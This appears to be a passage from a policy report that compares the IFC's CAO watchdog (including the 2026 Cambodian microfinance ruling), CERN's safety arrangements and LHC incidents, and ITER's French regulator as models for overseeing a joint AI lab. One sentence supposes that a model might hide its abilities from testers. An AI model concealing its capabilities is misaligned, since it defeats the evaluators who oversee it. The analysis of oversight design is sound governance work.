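- **Final say.** CAO would decide whether to investigate, but management could object on limited technical grounds and ask the Board to review the decision. If CAO found a breach and related harm, management would write an action plan for the Board to approve.

A duty to cooperate helps CAO only if IFC management fulfills it. In 2023 *The Intercept* alleged that IFC management had interfered with a CAO inquiry into Bridge International Academies, a chain of private schools in Africa whose problems included allegations of child sexual abuse. The law firm Freshfields then investigated and found no intent to obstruct CAO, but concluded that IFC could have cooperated faster and more rigorously, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' *International Finance Corporation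 watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance*.

Day listed management's right to ask for a Board review as one of the policy's weaknesses. She also objected that people could not complain about a project until the Board had approved it. That second limit would be a serious flaw in a joint AI lab, because the safety authority has to act before a release.

The action plan was another weak point. The procedure works smoothly as long as management accepts that it has something to correct. The Cambodian case tested what would happen if management denied that it did.

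### Eighteen borrowers in Cambodia

Cambodia has more microfinance borrowers per head than any other country. Microfinance began as small loans to poor people whom banks turned away. But the average Cambodian loan grew from $409 in 2006 to $4,578 in 2023, or from 67% to 188% of annual output per person, according to CAO's *Compliance Investigation Report Regarding IFC's Exposure to Financial Institutions in Cambodia* (2025). Borrowers usually pledge a land title as security.

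On 10 February 2022 two Cambodian human rights groups, LICADHO and Equitable Cambodia, complained to CAO on behalf of people who had borrowed from six lenders. IFC had financed three of the lenders directly and the others through investment funds. The case came to cover 18 borrowers and 13 IFC investments. The borrowers, who kept their names secret for fear of reprisals, said that loan officers had pressured them into oversized loans without checking whether they could repay. They said that when they fell behind, the officers harassed them at home, threatened to bring them before local authorities, and pushed them to sell land or take their children out of school to work.

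CAO explored mediation, but the parties could not agree to it. In November 2022 IFC said that its environmental and social policy does not cover lending and debt collection, a position it has held ever since. It also offered to help the borrowers get the lenders to review their cases, but the borrowers' representatives did not take up the offer.

On 13 June 2023 CAO decided to investigate. Sixteen days later IFC management asked the Board to review that decision, arguing that the complaint lay outside CAO's mandate. The Board had ten working days to consider the request but extended this to 28 July. IFC presented its case to a Board committee on 21 July and withdrew the request on the final day, according to the chronology in CAO's *Cambodia*. IFC may have expected to lose, but that is a guess. The investigation went ahead without any ruling on whether the policy applied.

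CAO sent its report to the Board on 14 October 2025. The report concluded that IFC had broken its own policy when it examined the lenders before investing and when it supervised them afterwards. It found that these failures had contributed to the loss of land and income, to hunger, and to threats against borrowers. CAO made seven recommendations, five for Cambodia and two for IFC's practice everywhere.

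### The dispute over one policy

IFC conceded much of this. Its staff met all 18 borrowers in November 2025, accepted that the harms were serious, and recorded that all had felt pressured or threatened by loan officers. Most said they had sold land to repay debt. IFC was less sure of the cause, because all of them had also borrowed from lenders unconnected with it, some since 2007. The lenders connected with IFC had not been able to examine the cases because they did not know who the borrowers were. But IFC's main objection was about what the policy meant.

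IFC's *Management Report in Relation to the CAO Compliance Investigation Report* (2026) starts from a footnote in the 2012 Sustainability Policy, which defines social impacts as those on the "surrounding community and workers" that result from the business activity IFC supports. IFC holds that this activity is whatever the borrower does with the money. On this reading, if a family borrows to plant cassava, the policy protects the neighbours and field hands from harm caused by the cultivation. The family is a customer of the bank, and the policy does not list customers among the people it protects. IFC protects customers through separate client protection principles, which deal with matters such as excessive debt and abusive collection.

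CAO may judge whether IFC obeyed its policies but not whether the policies are good enough. IFC also argued that if CAO could treat every subject the policy doesn't exclude as covered, CAO would be rewriting the policy and then finding IFC in breach of the new version.

CAO read the same documents as covering borrowers. The framework applies to all IFC projects and the full range of their risks unless it specifically excludes something, and CAO found no exclusion for borrowers. The policy commits IFC to ensuring that the costs of development do not fall disproportionately on poor or vulnerable people, a description that fits many microfinance customers. It also requires every bank that IFC finances to run a system for managing environmental and social risks. IFC's list of things it will not finance names microfinance in a clause about activities that encroach on Indigenous land without consent.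 Seven of the 18 borrowers were Indigenous, and the lenders had accepted land within their communities' territory as security.

IFC replied that the clause was meant to cover a small business whose work encroaches on such land, not an Indigenous person who mortgages a plot. It also warned that CAO's reading might discourage lenders from serving Indigenous borrowers at all.

CAO gave IFC credit for its client protection work and asked whether that work had achieved what the policy requires, without insisting on one particular set of procedures. It concluded that IFC did not monitor lenders' treatment of borrowers after approving an investment. IFC says it makes annual site visits and interviews staff, but it accepts that its monitoring needs strengthening and is introducing formal procedures, which gives CAO's criticism some support.

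The footnote is IFC's best evidence, because a definition normally counts for more than a general promise to protect the vulnerable. Yet it would be strange for a policy to protect poor people living beside a cassava field but not the poor family that had borrowed to plant it. The practice of other development banks is inconclusive. IFC points out that the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development and the Asian Development Bank recently clarified that their own policies cover consumers only on product safety, which suggests that the older wording was open to argument. IFC acknowledges that the European Investment Bank has taken the opposite approach since 2022.

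### The decision of 23 June 2026

On 5 February 2026 IFC told the Board that it had broken no policy and so would not present an action plan. IFC itself says that CAO makes recommendations for such a plan when CAO finds a breach. IFC had replaced CAO's view of the breach with its own, and unless the Board objected, management would have the final say on a finding about itself.

The Board approved IFC's report on 23 June and, in a statement that IFC (2026) published the next day, "recognized that there has been no policy noncompliance". The directors explained at length why they value microfinance, noting that some 1.3 billion adults have no bank account and that IFC's clients in Cambodia had reached more than 400,000 very small businesses and 1.7 million farmers. They also praised IFC's two decades of work on regulating the Cambodian market. They gave no reasons for concluding that IFC had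 complied, but presumably they accepted its argument about the policy's scope.

The Board did approve a "Special Management Action Plan" to help the 18 borrowers. IFC will hire a local facilitator to help them get easier repayment terms, such as longer schedules or adjusted interest, and to guide them through Cambodia's complaint and mediation services. IFC will also support creating a financial ombudsman and better training for about 65,000 loan officers.

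IFC had proposed most of this in February and had offered to help with the individual cases as early as 2022. Some of the national complaint services did not exist then, so the later offer was more useful. The Board also assigned CAO to monitor the plan for the 18 borrowers, a step IFC had not proposed.

Human Rights Watch (2026) called the plan completely inadequate because it contains no compensation, debt relief or return of land and relies on complaint channels that both Human Rights Watch and CAO had found ineffective. IFC said that Cambodian rules on restructuring loans do not provide for debt forgiveness.

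The decision also affected people other than the 18 borrowers. Under the Board's full instructions, which CAO (2026) published on 6 July, CAO had to suspend its other microfinance cases, nine from Cambodia and one from Rwanda, and take no new ones until the Board had discussed the policy. It also had to ask 11 other Cambodian complainants whether they wanted the same help as the 18, without an investigation. The Board postponed the question of whether the policy should protect financial consumers at all until IFC next updated its Sustainability Framework.

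Ferretti announced her resignation on 25 June, effective 1 August. In *Announcement of Resignation of CAO Director General, Janine Ferretti*, Ferretti (2026) wrote that she had decided to resign "in the wake of the Board's decision". She did not criticise the directors. In its reply, published by IFC (2026), the Board thanked her and reaffirmed the importance of a strong, independent accountability mechanism.

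### A finding that led to a plan

Another CAO finding against IFC had a much more ordinary outcome in the same year. IFC had invested in An Binh Joint Stock Bank (ABBank) in Viet Nam, and Cambodian communities affected by a hydropower project complained. CAO found in November 2024 that IFC had not properly examined the environmental and social risks before investing. IFC's *Management Report and Management Action Plan* (2026) followed in March. The Board approved the plan, according to the IFC announcement reprinted in DevelopmentAid's *IFC reforms due diligence rules after Cambodia hydropower accountability probe*.

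In both cases the complainants were Cambodian, the complaint was linked to IFC through a bank it had financed, and CAO faulted IFC's checks. So the Board had not decided to ignore CAO in general, or to exempt investments in banks. One difference is that people living near a dam fit the policy's definition of a surrounding community easily, whereas a bank's borrowers do not. The other is that management brought the Board an action plan for ABBank but refused to write one for the Cambodian lenders, and the Board accepted management's position each time.

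### Governments, management and the right to interpret

The Cambodian decision might mean that member states had captured the process. They had a motive, because IFC has lent $6.2 billion to about 330 institutions serving very small and medium-sized businesses over the past 20 years, and any of those loans might produce a complaint if borrowers count as people whom the policy protects. Cambodia alone has about 1.5 million microfinance borrowers. But all the owners share that motive, so it is weak evidence that a particular government pushed for the result. Both ENDS's *World Bank Board Denies Recourse to Millions of Victims of Predatory Lending*, a statement signed by about 100 organisations and experts, asked the Board to publish each member's vote. Without the votes, outsiders cannot tell whether Cambodia's representative or a large shareholder led the push for the decision, or whether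 no one did.

Capture also requires a pattern, and there are some signs of one. ICIJ reported in 2025 that the Board had held back a damning CAO report on a rubber company in Liberia for over a year. Two Accountability Counsel staff members write in TriplePundit's *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (2026) that the Board approved a hydropower project in Bhutan on terms that denied local people access to CAO. They are campaigners writing an opinion piece, and the ABBank decision is evidence against a pattern. Three troubling decisions justify suspicion, but they do not establish that the Board regularly protects its investments at CAO's expense.

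It is easier to show that management got what it wanted. The Board accepted IFC's view of the policy and approved its report. It also suspended the newer Cambodian cases, which IFC had complained were undermining the lenders' own complaint systems. Management did not win on every point, since the directors brought in CAO as monitor and offered help to 11 more people. And if management withdrew its request in 2023 because it expected to lose, it could not count on the Board in advance. Still, Bank Information Center's *Statement on the World Bank Group Board’s Interference with Independent Accountability* (2026) is right that the decision freed management from having to write an action plan for the breaches CAO had found.

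IFC's owners and managers had the same interest in this case, so it may be a mistake to ask which of them won. A ruling for the borrowers would have exposed a large part of IFC's business to new complaints, which neither group would have welcomed.

The Board's best defence is that it was interpreting its own policy. The directors approve the rules that CAO applies, and someone has to be able to correct a watchdog that reads them too broadly. Otherwise an appointed office could impose duties on the member states' institution that the states had never accepted. In a joint lab, testers with that freedom could keep widening the safety standard and cause repeated wrongful blocks.

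Both ENDS and the other signatories answer that the Board should not decide whether IFC complied, because the shareholders set up CAO to do that. They argue that if the directors can replace CAO's conclusions case by case, nobody can rely on CAO any longer, and it can no longer credibly protect IFC from legal liability. The Tata Mundra lawsuit shows that the legal risk is real, and people who do not trust an internal watchdog have a stronger reason to go to court.

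The Board's timing also weakens its defence. The directors faced the same question in July 2023, before CAO had made any findings, and an answer then would have been a decision about the policy. By June 2026 they knew that a "yes" would mean a finding against IFC and possibly many more complaints. They cleared IFC under the existing policy without explaining how they read it, and postponed the general question of whom the policy should protect. The directors had a fair claim to interpret their policy, but because they did so after the findings, without giving reasons, and in favour of their own institution, their interpretation is hard to distinguish from a decision to protect it.

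Similar disputes would probably arise in a joint AI lab. Suppose its testers report that a model is alarmingly good at changing people's political opinions, and management replies that the safety framework covers only cyberattacks and biological weapons. If the council can decide after testing whether the framework applies, it can clear the model without disputing any test results. The founding treaty could require questions of coverage to go to the council before testing starts, and specify that any narrowing of the framework applies only to later models.

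Moving CAO from the president to the Board therefore had a mixed result. The president had a more obvious conflict of interest, but under him IFC could only dispute a finding or respond to it weakly. The Board could declare that there had been no breach and then stop CAO from investigating similar complaints. The critics call the Board's decision to do this unprecedented, and one such decision in five years does not show how often the directors will repeat it. It does show that a watchdog can gain independence from management and still be overruled in management's favor.

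### One mechanism for the whole group

On 8 June, two weeks before the Cambodian decision, the directors voted to merge CAO with the Inspection Panel and the Dispute Resolution Service (World Bank Group, 2026). The new Independent Accountability Mechanism will investigate, settle disputes and give advice. A single vice president and director general will lead it and report directly to the Boards. The directors promised that its policies would not fall below existing standards and said that the merger would affect no active or pending cases. The suspension of the ten microfinance cases came from a separate decision.

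The Boards took charge of recruiting the new head and promised an open competition, but campaigners doubted the promise. More than 50 groups asked for civil society to take part in the selection, as CAO's policy required and as the Boards' task force had recommended. Both ENDS and its co-signatories complained that the Boards had not published the job posting or the terms of reference. According to the Bretton Woods Project, the task force's final report became public only after the directors had approved the merger. The first head will matter a great deal because the Boards have not yet settled the new body's policies.

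Bradlow and Hunter had proposed a different structure in May 2026, with the work split between two bodies covering the whole World Bank Group. A three-member panel, appointed by the Board and reporting to it, would investigate whether the institutions had followed their policies. Its permanent chair would serve six years and decide which cases needed the panel's attention, and the other two members would serve staggered six-year terms. They argue that three people can resist pressure from management and others better than one can, and that a report all three agree on carries more weight.

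A separate office would settle disputes, and its head would report to the president. Bradlow and Hunter think this might encourage the institution to do more to resolve complaints itself. The head would also meet the Board regularly and could request further meetings without the president's permission. It makes sense to treat dispute settlement and investigation differently, because a settlement often needs management to change a project or put pressure on a client, which the president can order, while an investigation needs to be independent of management.

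The directors chose one body with one head instead. A panel would have coped better with a resignation like Ferretti's, since two members would have remained. It might also have made the Cambodian finding more awkward to reject. But Bradlow and Hunter designed their panel mainly to withstand pressure from management, and the Board that appointed it could still have overruled it.

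## CERN, where safety staff answer to the Director-General

CERN runs particle accelerators on a site that straddles the French-Swiss border. Its member states (22 in 2017) vote in the CERN Council. The Council appoints the Director-General, who manages the laboratory. Proposals for a joint AI lab often cite CERN as a precedent.

At CERN the safety staff are part of management. CERN's safety policy makes the Director-General "ultimately responsible for Safety". The Health, Safety and Environment unit (HSE) assists with safety, monitors whether people follow the rules, and reports directly to the Director-General. CERN modernised these arrangements in 2014 but kept the unit in management. HSE's legal adviser, Angela Goehring-Crinon, explained in a CERN article that safety responsibilities still "follow the hierarchical line", so each department head is responsible for safety in their department.

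*The CERN Safety Policy and Organization in matters of Safety* (Goehring-Crinon, 2017) describes two exceptions. Radiation protection belongs exclusively to a specialist group inside HSE, and occupational medicine belongs to the medical service.

### The power to stop work

Besides advising, HSE clears installations, equipment and projects with major safety implications, according to its head, Delille (2022). The radiation group can authorise an installation that complies with CERN's radiation rules and suspend one that does not, according to *Radiation Protection at CERN* (Widorski, 2019). It also monitors work in progress. If a team's combined radiation dose exceeds the estimate by 50%, or one worker's dose exceeds it by 30%, the job stops until it has been reassessed and approved again.

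CERN's *Safety at work* specifies that HSE grants clearance "on behalf of the Director-General". This probably makes little difference on an ordinary day. Acting on the Director-General's authority may even work better than having weak authority of its own, because a group leader who ignored a suspension would be defying the head of the laboratory. The arrangement would matter if the Director-General wanted the work to go ahead.

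Operations managers also take part in safety decisions. The leader of the radiation group sits on the committee that reviews interventions with high radiation risks, but the manager of the accelerator complex or a deputy chairs it. The manager is responsible for operating the accelerators safely and reports to the Director-General.

HSE's strongest lever of the five is access to information. HSE is a department under the Director-General, who can therefore influence appointment, dismissal and the unit's budget, and who carries the final responsibility. The member states can put pressure on the safety staff mainly through the Director-General, whom they appoint. This protects the staff from any one government better than the World Bank's arrangement protects the Inspection Panel, but it does little to protect them from the Director-General.

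### The case for embedding

The best argument for CERN's arrangement is that people who know a machine can judge its safety early. In 2021, 47 of HSE's 160 staff worked in the radiation group. They assess new accelerators while the design can still change, install the radiation monitors, and check workers' recorded doses every day. An outside inspector who arrived shortly before start-up would have to learn about the machine from documents, and could suggest changes only after most of it had been built.

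The results look good. Widorski reports that more than 90% of workers' annual radiation doses are below 100 microsieverts, while the limit for the most exposed category of staff is 20,000. These are CERN's own figures, but its dosimetry service has official Swiss accreditation and sends the results to both host states for their national registers.

Radiation is an easy case, though, because a dosimeter gives a number and regulations set a limit, so a manager who disliked the result would have trouble disputing it. Testers at a joint AI lab would have much less evidence to cite if they thought a model was hiding its abilities. CERN's record supports embedding for hazards that staff can measure well, which nobody can yet do for the hazards at issue in most disagreements about frontier models.

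### Host states that can ask

France and Switzerland provide an outside check on radiation at CERN, but they have little power to compel it to act. CERN is an intergovernmental organisation under international law. Goehring-Crinon explains that national officials may not enter its premises without the Director-General's approval and cannot impose coercive measures on it.

Different rules used to apply on the French and Swiss sides of the border, although, as CERN pointed out, the facilities are technically a single entity. France, Switzerland and CERN replaced those rules with the *Accord entre le Conseil fédéral suisse, le Gouvernement de la République française* (2010). The agreement leaves the primary responsibility for safety with CERN. CERN writes its own radiation rules and submits them to the two national authorities for *homologation*, in which the authorities recognize in writing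 that the rules protect people as well as national law would. The authorities must take CERN's operating needs into account when they decide.

The parties meet at least twice a year. The authorities visit the site on dates and topics agreed with CERN, and can arrange further visits if circumstances require. After each visit they send a letter, and CERN must answer their observations and requests. It must also report significant radiation events without delay.

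The agreement preserves each government's right to protect its own security, which may include *asking* CERN to suspend operations. Disputes about the agreement that cannot be settled amicably go to the president of the CERN Council, who can attempt a settlement or pass them to the Council. If that fails, a single arbitrator decides. A dispute between CERN and its regulators may therefore first go to a body made up of CERN's owners.

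ASN, the French nuclear safety authority, saw the agreement as a gain in oversight. In *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (2010), it welcomed a common legal basis for the "control" of all CERN's present and future installations. According to CERN, the authorities also keep their own radiation monitors on the site, so they have some information that CERN does not supply.

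French experts reviewed the Large Hadron Collider's safety documents in the years before it started, under an earlier agreement. Roy (2007), a member of the safety unit in CERN's accelerator department, described CERN and the French side as equal partners, "not operator vs authority", but admitted that the agreement's wording contradicted this. He advised international organisations never to waive their rights by submitting to national licensing.

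The review was still serious. It took more than two years and covered an 832-page safety report and 135 pages of operating rules, and the two sides exchanged some 300 pages of questions and answers. The French experts made no formal recommendations in the end, which Roy said had never happened before. He asked whether CERN had conceded too much too easily and answered that agreement on safety was a good thing, a year before the LHC broke down.

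### A bad joint in the magnet circuit

The LHC is a ring 27 kilometres long, divided into eight sectors. Superconducting magnets, cooled with liquid helium, bend two beams of protons around it in opposite directions. The first beams went round on 10 September 2008. On 19 September, engineers were still testing the last sector at higher current when a connection between two magnets failed.

A superconducting cable carries current without resistance as long as it stays extremely cold. A small resistive zone probably formed in this connection as the current rose, according to CERN Courier's *Mobilizing for the LHC* (2009). The zone heated up until the connection gave way, and an electric arc punctured the helium enclosure. Helium rushed into the insulating vacuum around the magnets faster than the relief valves could let it out. The pressure pushed magnets weighing many tonnes off their supports,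 but nobody was in the tunnel.

In October CERN announced that proper safety procedures had been in force and that the safety systems had "performed as expected". The Director-General, Robert Aymar, called the incident "unforeseen". The announcement was fair about the protection of people, but the equipment had performed less well than it suggested.

An internal task force under Philippe Lebrun, who had headed CERN's accelerator technology department, reported in 2009. Its *Report of the Task Force on the Incident of 19 September 2008 at the LHC* put the resistance of the faulty joint at roughly 220 billionths of an ohm, several hundred times that of a good one. The electrical protection system was not sensitive enough to detect a slowly warming joint. Temperature records from an earlier test at lower current showed abnormal heating in that part of the tunnel, but engineers recognised it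 only after the incident. The designers had sized the relief valves for a helium flow of about two kilograms a second, and the actual flow was around ten times that.

The first estimates of the damage were too low. In October, Physics World reported that up to 29 magnets needed repair and that CERN expected to run at the full energy of 7 teraelectronvolts (TeV) per beam in 2009. In December, CERN's *Follow up of the incident of 19 September 2008 at the LHC* (2008) described how engineers had warmed the sector to room temperature and opened the connections between magnets for inspection. CERN eventually removed 53 magnets from the tunnel. It also added helium relief ports, strengthened the magnets' anchors, and installed detectors that could pick up a much smaller voltage across a joint.

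Before the restart, Steve Myers, the Director of Accelerators, asked a panel to assess the remaining risks. According to CERN's *Risk Panel Report*, all the members had first-hand experience of similar systems, and only one took part in the daily repair work. The panel was more detached than the repair team, but it still reported to Myers, who had to get the machine running.

Beams returned in November 2009. By then measurements had revealed weak joints elsewhere in the ring, so CERN decided not to go straight to full energy. The LHC ran at 3.5 TeV per beam in 2010 and 2011 and at 4 TeV in 2012, then closed for about two years while workers reinforced more than 10,000 connections. It resumed at 6.5 TeV in 2015. This caution delayed running at higher energies, but physicists still discovered the Higgs boson in 2012, at little more than half the design energy.

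### Could the collider destroy the Earth?

A broken magnet mainly harms CERN, but some critics feared that the LHC's collisions might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

CERN published two safety assessments of the LHC. Six physicists wrote the first, *Study of Potentially Dangerous Events During Heavy-Ion Collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003), and found no basis for any conceivable threat. Only one of them, Peter Sonderegger, came from CERN. Five physicists wrote the second, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008). Four belonged to CERN's theory group, and the fifth, Igor Tkachev, worked in Moscow. CERN relied more heavily on its own staff for the later report, when the machine was nearly ready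 and public concern had grown.

The main argument in both reports is based on cosmic rays, particles from space that strike the Earth at very high energies. Ellis and colleagues calculated that over the Earth's lifetime these impacts had produced about as many collisions of LHC energy as 100,000 complete LHC programmes would. The Earth has survived them, so such collisions appear to be harmless.

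This argument has a gap. Anything a cosmic ray creates keeps moving at great speed and might pass straight through the Earth, whereas two beams meeting head-on could create something slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold. Most physicists expected tiny black holes to evaporate at once, as Stephen Hawking had predicted, but nobody had observed this. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore assumed that the black holes did not evaporate. They argued that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even the fast ones, and that the long survival of such stars rules out any black hole that could grow quickly enough to threaten the Earth. Giddings worked in California, while Mangano worked at CERN and also co-wrote the 2008 safety report.

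Five members of the Scientific Policy Committee, a body of scientists that advises the Council, then reviewed the report and endorsed its arguments. The five included the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft. The committee presented its conclusions to the Council in June 2008, less than three months before the first beams circulated.

This gave the assessment a second set of readers who did not work for the Director-General. But they were mostly particle physicists, and the LHC was the most important project in their field. Like the physicists at CERN and the governments that had paid for the machine, they had reasons to want it to start. Adding reviewers from the same field could do little to remove that pressure.

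### Three criticisms

Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected to how such assessments treated small probabilities. In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004) he examined earlier papers on strangelets, written mainly about a collider at Brookhaven in the United States. One of them, by three theorists working at CERN, used astronomical evidence to bound the probability of disaster at 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million. That sounds negligible, but a disaster would have killed about six billion people at the time:

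2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6,000,000,000 = 120 expected deaths

Few ethics committees would approve an experiment on those terms. Kent argued that the bound was not sufficient reassurance, though he acknowledged that physicists also had theoretical reasons to think the true risk was far lower. He calculated that, to match ordinary policy on radiation hazards, the risk should not exceed about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even if one gave no weight to future generations. He wanted society to agree on an acceptable risk in advance, and experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate.

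Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg added a problem that would remain even if every assessor were impartial. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010) they pointed out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster *if its argument is sound*. The reader needs the overall probability. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

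Suppose, for illustration, that a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but one in a thousand arguments of this quality contains a serious flaw. If the chance of disaster given a flawed argument is one in a thousand, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. The flaw might be in the physical theory, the model of the situation, or the arithmetic. Ord and colleagues praised the thoroughness of the LHC's safety arguments and did not claim that the collider was dangerous, but they denied that such arguments could be infallible.

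Several independent arguments make a safety case stronger, because a disaster then requires all of them to fail. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. Authors who work side by side and all trained in particle physics may well make related mistakes, so outside assessors are useful even when nobody doubts the insiders' honesty.

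In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), law professor Eric Johnson asked what a judge could do with such a dispute. Opponents of the LHC had sued in Hawaii, where a court dismissed the case in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction, and CERN's immunity kept it out of national courts in Europe. Johnson argued that judges can examine the people and institutions behind a scientific opinion, even though they cannot settle questions of particle physics. They can ask whether the theory is new and unstable, whether the experts have had to correct themselves before, and whether careers or loyalties might have biased them. Under this approach, the fact that four of five authors worked at CERN is relevant evidence, though it does not show that they were wrong.

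CERN had answers to some of this. The cosmic-ray argument rests largely on observation, so it would hold even if many speculative theories were wrong. The 2008 work also addressed a critics' objection by showing that the LHC would be safe even if Hawking was wrong about black holes evaporating. CERN published its reasoning so that any physicist could challenge it, and cited the Scientific Policy Committee's review as evidence of outside scrutiny. Its defenders could add that people with no stake in particle physics seldom know enough to check the calculations.

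These are good answers to the claim that the LHC was dangerous, but they do not address Kent's point about procedure, because CERN did not ask an outside body to set an acceptable level of risk before its physicists began work. Years of safe operation do not show that the risk was acceptably low. A one-in-a-million risk would be far too high for an experiment that could kill everyone, yet at that level the LHC would almost certainly have run without incident.

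### Capture and ordinary error

The magnet failure looks like ordinary error rather than capture. The task force reported no evidence that safety staff had objected and been overruled, or had kept quiet to protect the schedule. Engineers missed a warning in data they already had, and the designers underestimated how large an accident could be. The joint would presumably have failed whenever somebody raised the magnet current far enough. CERN did send beams round the ring in September 2008 before it had finished testing the last sector, which might suggest haste, but those first beams needed only a low current.

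Lebrun's former department had been responsible for the magnets and their cooling, so a task force led from there was well placed to find a bad joint but less likely to ask whether its own managers had pressed people too hard. The French review took place before the failure and did not prevent it, but it was not a fair test of outside oversight, because the reviewers were concerned mainly with radiation, access and the environment and had no particular reason to inspect the soldering.

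CERN was also willing to run at about half energy for three years, which suggests that its managers would not sacrifice safety to a schedule. But they had a strong reason to be cautious, because another accident would have wrecked their own machine. The managers of a joint AI lab might not have that incentive. If they released a model that helped attackers break into hospitals, patients would suffer most of the harm, and the lab would still have its model.

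The collider reports are a better test of independence, since the public would have borne the risk while physicists gained most from the experiment. CERN wanted to run the machine, and it chose the assessors, employed most of the second group, and sought a review from people in the same field. This was a serious conflict of interest, but it does not prove capture, and the conclusions seem to have been correct on the available evidence. An honest and entirely independent panel would probably have approved the LHC too, so the case does not show what CERN's embedded experts would have done if the calculations had indicated a danger.

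## ITER, where the host country's nuclear regulator decides

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in the south of France. Its seven members are China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the European Union's atomic energy community. Europe bears 45.6% of the construction cost and the other six bear 9.1% each, mostly by supplying parts instead of money, according to the ITER Organization's *Rapport d'information 2025 sur la sûreté nucléaire et radioprotection du site ITER* (2026). The machine is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets hold extremely hot gas so that hydrogen nuclei fuse and release energy. The members want it to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power for more than six minutes, ten times the power used to heat the gas.

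The members cast votes in the ITER Council, which appoints a Director-General to run the project. The French nuclear regulator, not the Council or the Director-General, has the final say on nuclear safety, and it answers to no ITER body. The regulator was ASN until 1 January 2025, when France merged ASN with its technical institute to form ASNR.

### Giving up immunity on one subject

International organisations are usually immune from the law of the country where they work, as CERN is even on radiation safety. Grammatico-Vidal, who was the head legal adviser at France's own agency for ITER, explains in *The International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor (ITER) International Organisation* that without such privileges the host would dominate the other members.

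ITER's founders gave the organisation immunity for most purposes but not for safety. Article 14 of the founding agreement requires the organisation to follow French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing and several related subjects. Under Article 12, the organisation's privileges do not reduce this duty. France is not a party to the founding agreement, since Euratom signed for Europe, so France and the organisation concluded a separate Headquarters Agreement in 2007. That agreement brought the immunities into French law and arranged for French inspectors to enter the site.

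This regime was stricter than fusion laboratories were used to. Grammatico-Vidal notes that two earlier tokamaks, JET in England and Tore Supra in France, came under industrial environmental law rather than nuclear law. She suggests this may be because they held too little radioactive material to count as nuclear installations.

The agreement, whose text accompanies the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), also makes it hard for the members to weaken Article 14 later. When the Council cannot reach consensus, it settles most questions by a vote weighted by contribution, but any decision related to Article 14 needs the agreement of Euratom, the European member. The Council can recommend amendments to the agreement only if all seven members support them.

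Within ITER, the Director-General is responsible for safety, as at CERN. A Safety and Quality Department reports to him, and one of its sections carries out a second, independent check on safety work and deals with the regulator. Unlike CERN, ITER is subject to an outside regulator that reads the results and can refuse permission.

### The regulator's powers

A French decree of November 2012 authorised the creation of the plant. In November 2013 ASN added binding requirements, including several "hold points", steps that ITER may not take without the regulator's agreement. According to ASNR's *Une nouvelle autorité pour la sûreté nucléaire et la radioprotection* (2025), the regulator can also inspect the site and impose sanctions. It inspected the site five times in 2025. ITER can appeal against the regulator's decisions to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

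The applicant has to prove its case at each hold point, as developers would under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal. ITER is a useful test of how such a rule works once seven governments have spent billions.

### The refusal of January 2022

The chamber at the centre of ITER consists of nine steel sectors shaped like the segments of an orange. Workers fit each sector with a cooled thermal shield and two large magnets, lower the resulting module into a pit, and eventually weld the sectors together. Welding is very hard to undo, so ASN had placed a hold point before it.

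ITER applied for permission on 1 February 2021 and expected an answer within a year. On 25 January 2022 ASN's president, Bernard Doroszczuk, refused. ASN's *Demande d'engagement de l'assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l'intérieur du cryostat* (2022) gives three groups of reasons.

- **Radiation.** Fusion releases neutrons, which make the surrounding metal radioactive. ITER now expected more neutrons over the machine's life than its design allowed for. Its maps of radiation levels did not properly count the gradual build-up of radioactivity, and it had not finished designing the shielding.
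- **Weight.** The reactor stands on a concrete slab about 120 metres long and 80 metres wide, which rests on bearings that absorb earthquakes. ITER's calculations left out recent changes in the weight of the equipment. They also left out the fact that the slab had come away from some of its bearings.
- **Welding.** The first two sectors delivered to the site were slightly the wrong shape, so ITER could not be sure that its planned methods of welding them and checking the welds would work.

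The first two problems were connected, because if the radiation maps understated radiation levels, ITER would need more shielding, which would put more weight on the slab. When ASN let ITER pour the concrete in 2014, it asked ITER to prove, before installing any equipment, that the finished machine would not overload the slab. In 2022 ASN concluded that ITER could not prove this because the design was still changing.

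ASN recommended that ITER carry out a thorough design review, with outside contributions, before applying again. It also urged ITER to avoid any work on the misshapen sectors that would be difficult to reverse.

Management's public reply was much calmer. In *Tokamak assembly hold point* (2022), Gilles Perrier, who headed ITER's Safety and Quality Department, described hold points as a customary part of licensing and wrote that ASN had asked for "some further clarifications". He called the errors in the sectors "limited", did not mention the recommended design review, and reported no effect on the schedule so far. ITER hoped to provide the main answers by the middle of 2022.

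Perrier was right that regulators often ask for more evidence, and the second module would not have been ready to weld for several months anyway. But his forecast was far too optimistic. ITER did not send the regulator a new file on radiation and the reactor's supports until 2023 or later, and it scheduled the file on the vessel itself for 2026.

### Repairs and a later start

ITER lowered the first module into the pit in 2022 and did not count this as an irreversible step. Nuclear Engineering International reported that workers later had to lift the module out and take it apart for repair. The errors arose when the manufacturers welded each sector together from four segments. The sectors' edges no longer met closely enough for the automated welding tools, so workers built them up with extra metal and machined them back into shape.

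ITER also found leaks in the thermal shields, which help keep the magnets cold. Corrosion had cracked the cooling pipes welded to the panels, and ITER had to replace the pipes. According to the American Nuclear Society's *ITER leaders outline plan for component repairs and replacements* (2023), the component problems became public in late November 2022. "There is no scandal here," ITER's director-general said in January 2023, more than a year after staff first detected problems.

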